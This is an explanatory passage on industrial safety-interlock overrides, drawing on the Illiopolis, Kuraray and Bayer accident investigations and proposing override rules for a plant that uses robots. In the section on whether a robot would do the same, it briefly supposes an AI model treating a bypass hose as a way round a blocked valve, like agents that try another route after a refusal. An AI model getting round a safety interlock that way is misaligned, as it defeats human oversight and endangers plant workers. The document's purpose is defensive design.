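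After a lost connection, the library lift's controller recovers without help and the lift returns in human mode, so a robot has to request it again. After a fire alarm, the controller stays in its error state until somebody restarts it, as RMF@TRL describes. This distinction is useful because a fire alarm, unlike a lost connection, means that someone should check the building. A restart doesn't prove that anyone did, so a plant should also require a signed inspection.

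R1's gate can enforce this by keeping a number that changes with the state of the area. If the number is 57 before the alarm, it becomes 58 when the emergency begins and 59 when recovery begins. Every grant carries the number that was current when it took effect, and the gate rejects any grant whose number is no longer current. The 14:45 grant fails once the emergency begins because it carries 57, and the permission to close HV-100, which carries 58, ends when recovery begins. Having closed HV-100 doesn't entitle R1 to reopen it. Someone has to decide that liquid may flow to the pumps again and issue a new grant to turn the valve.

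## Overriding a safety interlock

An interlock can hold a valve shut when somebody has a good reason to open it, so many plants provide an override that deliberately and temporarily suspends the protection. On 23 April 2004, an operator at Formosa's PVC plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, used an override, probably at the wrong reactor. The explosion that followed killed five workers, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

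### The explosion at Illiopolis

The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride in reactors that stood in groups of four and extended through two floors. An operator on the upper floor ran the reactions, and a "blaster operator" cleaned the reactors between batches. He opened a hatch at the top, washed the walls with high-pressure water, then went downstairs and opened the bottom valve and the drain valve to let the water out. Opening the same two valves on a running reactor would release flammable vinyl chloride into the building. An interlock therefore held the bottom valve shut whenever the reactor's pressure was above 10 psi (0.7 bar).

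At about 10:30 p.m. the blaster operator was cleaning reactor D306, while every other reactor in that area was making PVC. The Board concluded that he went downstairs and mistakenly walked to D310, which was in the same position in another group of four. When its bottom valve did not open, he probably thought the valve was faulty and the reactor held only water. He disconnected the valve's air hoses and attached an emergency air hose, which opened the valve directly and bypassed the interlock. Plant staff estimate that the pressure in D310 was then about 70 psi. Because the operator died, investigators had to infer these events from the positions of the valves and hoses and from interviews with survivors.

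The shift supervisor saw liquid spraying from reactor D310 and foam about half a metre deep on the floor. Nobody had told him about the bypass, so he and the operators upstairs likely took the release for a malfunction and tried to vent the reactor. About 15,000 pounds (6,800 kg) of vinyl chloride escaped, and the vapour exploded within about five minutes. Four workers died in the explosion, a fifth died in hospital two weeks later, and three others were seriously injured.

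### Why the bypass existed

Making PVC releases heat. If cooling fails, the pressure can rise until a relief device vents vinyl chloride outdoors, and the company has to report the release to the authorities. Borden Chemical, the plant's previous owner, wanted to avoid this. In an emergency, its operators were to connect the overheating reactor to an empty one through the bottom valve and a transfer valve to give the contents more room. But the pressure would be well above 10 psi, so the interlock would have blocked the transfer. Borden therefore added the emergency hose with quick-connect fittings. A supervisor had to authorize its use but did not have to be present.

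The hose removed the interlock's protection during both emergency transfers and cleaning. A narrower bypass might have been enough, because an emergency transfer used the bottom valve and the transfer valve, whereas cleaning used the bottom valve and the drain valve. Control logic could have let the bottom valve open above 10 psi only for a transfer to an empty reactor, with the drain valve kept shut.

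Borden's hazard reviewers had identified the weakness in 1992. They recommended having a supervisor witness every bypass and replacing the hose with a device that required a supervisor's key, but the company did neither. In 1999 another review team recognized that emptying a running reactor by mistake, which had already happened, could cause a fire and injuries, but accepted the interlock, the written procedure and training as sufficient protection.

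After Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it removed the group leaders, who were experienced workers and knew when a bypass was justified. That left one shift supervisor to cover the whole site. Operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to find out whether a reactor was running.

About 60 days before the explosion, another operator used the hose without authorization and sent the contents of a running reactor to a tank, which then vented vinyl chloride outdoors. Formosa retrained its operators on the approval rule and set a 1 April deadline for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the hose was still in place 22 days after the deadline. The Board found no record of whether the blaster operator had attended the retraining.

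The plant could have locked the hose in a cabinet the same day, before settling on a final design, and given the key to someone on each shift. This would have slightly delayed a real emergency transfer, but that would have been easier to defend than two months of open access.

### Whether a robot would do the same

Anyone on the lower floor could pick up the hose, and a robot with a good hand could connect it, since a quick-connect fitting needs only a push. An AI model tasked with emptying a reactor might treat the hose as an ordinary way to open a stuck valve, much as some software agents try another route after a refusal. A robot would probably repeat this failure, and a fleet could make it worse because every robot with the same software could repeat it. R1's gate would prevent this because the hose would not be on R1's list of permitted contacts.

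No one else could tell that the hose was being used, either. A robot could report each contact to the control room immediately, but if it mistook D310 for D306, it would report that it had emptied D306. A switch on the hose fitting would give a more reliable signal and would also work when a person connects the hose.

The blaster operator did not ask anyone to authorize the bypass, and the person who could have was somewhere else. A robot can ask by radio within seconds, and its gate can block the bypass until someone answers. But a supervisor who hears that D306 contains only water and has a stuck valve may well agree from his desk. If he has to go to the reactor before he agrees, he has a chance to read its number.

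Finally, the operator's own reading of the labels was the only check on which reactor it was. A robot could also go to the wrong reactor, but a tag reader like R1's or the pressure signal from the plant's controller might catch the mistake. A reading of 70 psi would have shown that D310 was not full of washing water.

The blocked valve was itself evidence of a mistake. Suppose that in 10,000 cleanings an operator goes to the wrong reactor 10 times, and that at the right reactor the valve sticks 50 times. The valve then fails to open 60 times, and in 10 of those cases, or one in six, the interlock is preventing a disaster. A stuck valve is more likely, but using the hose would still carry a one-in-six chance of disaster, which is far too high. R1 should therefore treat being blocked by an interlock as a sign that it may have the wrong equipment or the wrong information, and call a person.

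### How IEC 61511 treats overrides

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, covers their specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance (iTeh Standards, *IEC 61511-1:2016*). A bypass in the standard's sense blocks the automatic trip but leaves the measurements and alarms visible to the operator, according to the trade site Instrumentation Tools. The Illiopolis hose was cruder because it cut the valve off from its controller.

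Plants use two main kinds of override. A maintenance override suspends a trip while a technician tests or replaces a sensor. An operational override suspends a trip that would make a normal step impossible. For example, a trip for low pressure at a pump's outlet would prevent the pump from starting, so the logic may suspend it for the first 30 seconds. An operational override can end automatically, either when a timer runs out or when the pressure is high enough. A maintenance override is easier to forget because it usually ends only when somebody reports that the work is finished.

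According to Instrumentation Tools, engineers should analyse the hazards before they provide any override, and the safety system's specification must state how people will control and then clear each override. Under the operating rules quoted by Schneider Electric, which makes safety systems, a plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. The rules also require operators to know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before they remove it, and how long it may last.

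The time limit matters because the risk grows with every hour the override stays on. If a plant needs a certain trip once in ten years on average, the chance of needing it in a given hour is about one in 88,000. If someone forgets the override for 30 days, the chance of needing the trip during that time is about one in 120. Both figures understate the risk, since people use overrides mostly during repairs and start-ups, when faults are more common. Marszal, in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, insists on both a time limit and compensating measures.

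After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other American PVC plants adopted similar rules. A manager must sign a written permit that names the substitute protection, and staff must reassess each bypassed interlock every 24 hours. The Board thinks such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would likely have prevented the accident.

### Supervisor override and emergency accounts

In the industrial security standard IEC 62443-3-3, "supervisor override" means that a supervisor sets aside the current limits on a user's authority for a fixed time or sequence of events, not that someone bypasses an interlock. CIP, an open-source project for industrial Linux systems, describes the corresponding requirement for components as temporarily raising a normal user's privileges in a way that the system records and controls. Buyers should check that a product offers supervisor override. WinCC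 OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for a control-room software package, lists both supervisor override and dual approval as "Fail".

A supervisor override changes who may act but not the condition of the plant. An operator with higher privileges can give a command normally reserved for her supervisor, but D310 still contains vinyl chloride at 70 psi. In R1's decision rule, a supervisor can supply a missing grant or approval, but she cannot use her rank to make the *Plant* or *NoLock* term true. She also doesn't need to raise R1's privileges, because she can have the fleet software issue a new grant for the one action she wants, with all the usual limits.

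Computer systems often have emergency accounts too, which administrators call "break-glass" accounts. They give wide access when the normal login service has failed or the responsible person is away. Administrators typically keep the password in a safe, every use sends an alert, and afterwards someone reviews what the user did and changes the password. Some hospitals similarly let a doctor open the record of a patient who is not hers if she states a reason, which a reviewer checks later.

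Emergency access to patient records works because treating a patient without her history may be dangerous, and because doctors know they could be fired for opening a record without good reason. The threat of dismissal does not deter R1, and a review the next morning does not undo a release. R1 and the fleet software should therefore have no access to emergency accounts, and the passwords should not be in files that the AI model can read. People need an emergency account for the robots in case the login server fails while R1 is blocking a corridor. That account should let them stop and park robots, but not send a robot to a valve.

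### When the lock itself causes harm

Strict control of overrides creates its own risks. A failed sensor can hold shut a valve that has to open, and shutting a plant down for every sensor repair would mean more start-ups, which are dangerous. Where no official override exists, people may improvise one. At Illiopolis, wooden blocks hung beside the valves of the water-spray system so that maintenance workers could keep it from going off, and nothing ensured that they removed the blocks afterward.

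A fire at Kuraray's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, is a good test of the argument because an override was too easy to use and a protective valve was too hard to use. On 19 May 2018, the company was restarting a reactor after maintenance when the ethylene pressure rose until a relief valve opened. The relief pipe pointed sideways, towards an area where contractors were working. Their welding probably ignited the gas, and the fire injured 23 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022).

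That morning, a control-room operator had switched off the reactor's high-pressure interlock while trying to find out why liquid would not drain. The cause was a closed hand valve. Somebody opened it, but the interlock stayed off and the start-up continued. When the pressure reached 640 psi, the interlock should have opened a cooling valve automatically. Kuraray had a procedure for bypassing interlocks but did not use it. A time limit on the bypass, or an on-screen list of disabled protections, might have reminded the operators to turn the interlock back on.

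The same operators could have lowered the pressure with an emergency valve that sent gas to the flare, where it burns safely. To use it, they had to fill out a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove a plastic lock from the switch. The pressure stayed above 640 psi for 87 minutes, and neither operator asked for permission. The Board concluded that these restrictions contributed to the accident and recommended removing them.

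The operators had 87 minutes, which was plenty of time to fill out the form. But they had no instructions on when to open the valve, were trying to stay within an environmental limit on what they sent to the flare, and had received 552 alarms from the control system in three and a half hours. The Board considers the sideways pipe the most important factor in the injuries. Still, a lock and a form are suited to a control that operators should almost never use, and they may have discouraged the operators from using the valve.

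Kuraray's controls should have made it harder to switch off the interlock, which removes a protection, and easier to send gas to the flare, which moves the reactor towards a safe state. The counter-argument is right about the emergency valve, but it doesn't justify how casually the operator switched off the interlock. The Illiopolis hose is harder to classify because it could help when a reactor overheated but was deadly during cleaning. The logic for such a device has to check the state of the plant before allowing its use.

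The argument does not justify letting robots override protection either. After the fire, Kuraray made the emergency valve open automatically at the high-pressure alarm, as its own hazard team had recommended in 2015, so no person or robot has to open it.

Bypassed interlocks also played a part in the runaway reaction at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, on 28 August 2008. The reaction killed two workers and injured eight, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011). The Board found that the unit was starting up with interlocks bypassed, inadequately trained operators and procedures that nobody had reviewed. The Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) includes its recommendation that every Bayer hazard analysis examine the risk of people intentionally bypassing safeguards. A plant with robots should also examine the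 risk of a robot bypassing them.

### Override rules for a plant with robots

R1 should never apply or extend an override. An interlock exists partly to catch R1's mistakes, and it cannot do that if R1 can switch it off. R1 may report a faulty sensor and ask for an override, but only a person may approve or apply it. If the switch is somewhere too dangerous to enter, an operator can drive R1's arm there by remote control under a grant for that one switch. The record should then name the operator as the person who applied the override.

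Suppose that the day after the seal replacement, P-101 is running again and its inlet pressure transmitter has started to drift. The transmitter stops the pump if the pressure falls too low, so a technician needs an override to replace it. The invented record could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protection suspended | Low inlet pressure trip on P-101 |
| Reason | Replace a drifting transmitter |
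| Requested by | Instrument technician |
| Authorized by | Shift supervisor, at the pump, after scanning its tag |
| Applied with | Key switch; the supervisor carries the key |
| Substitute protection | Field operator at the local gauge, with the pump's stop button in reach |
| Time | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Display and alarm | On the control-room screen throughout; alarm at 10:50 |
| Robots | No robot may work any valve that feeds P-101 |
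| Removal | New reading compared with the gauge, trip tested, key back with the supervisor |

The line about robots is easy to overlook. From 10:00 to 11:00, the trip cannot protect P-101 if R1 closes HV-101 by mistake, so the gate should treat *Plant* as false for any action whose failure the trip would have caught. R1's camera can also watch the gauge, but it does not count as the substitute protection because the field operator can stop the pump in a few seconds without relying on an AI model.

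At 11:00 the override could end automatically. If the technician had not finished, the trip would detect no pressure and stop P-101. That would be a nuisance here but could be dangerous if the pump supplied cooling water to a reactor. For such a pump, the 10:50 alarm should require the supervisor to either authorize a new override or begin an orderly shutdown.

The gate needs its own signal from the key switch, because a form can be late or wrong. The log should show the pressure and other readings when the override began, who was at the pump, every command the gate blocked during the override, and when the trip passed its test.

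Someone who neither requested nor authorized the override should review it within a day. The reviewer, perhaps a process safety engineer, checks that the protection works again and asks whether the job needed the override. If the same trip needs overriding every week, the plant probably has a poor sensor or an unsuitable limit.

After unauthorized use, the site should secure the switch or hose the same day, even if the redesign takes months. If a robot has reached for an override device, the site should also keep every robot with the same software from working near such devices until engineers know why the gate allowed the movement.
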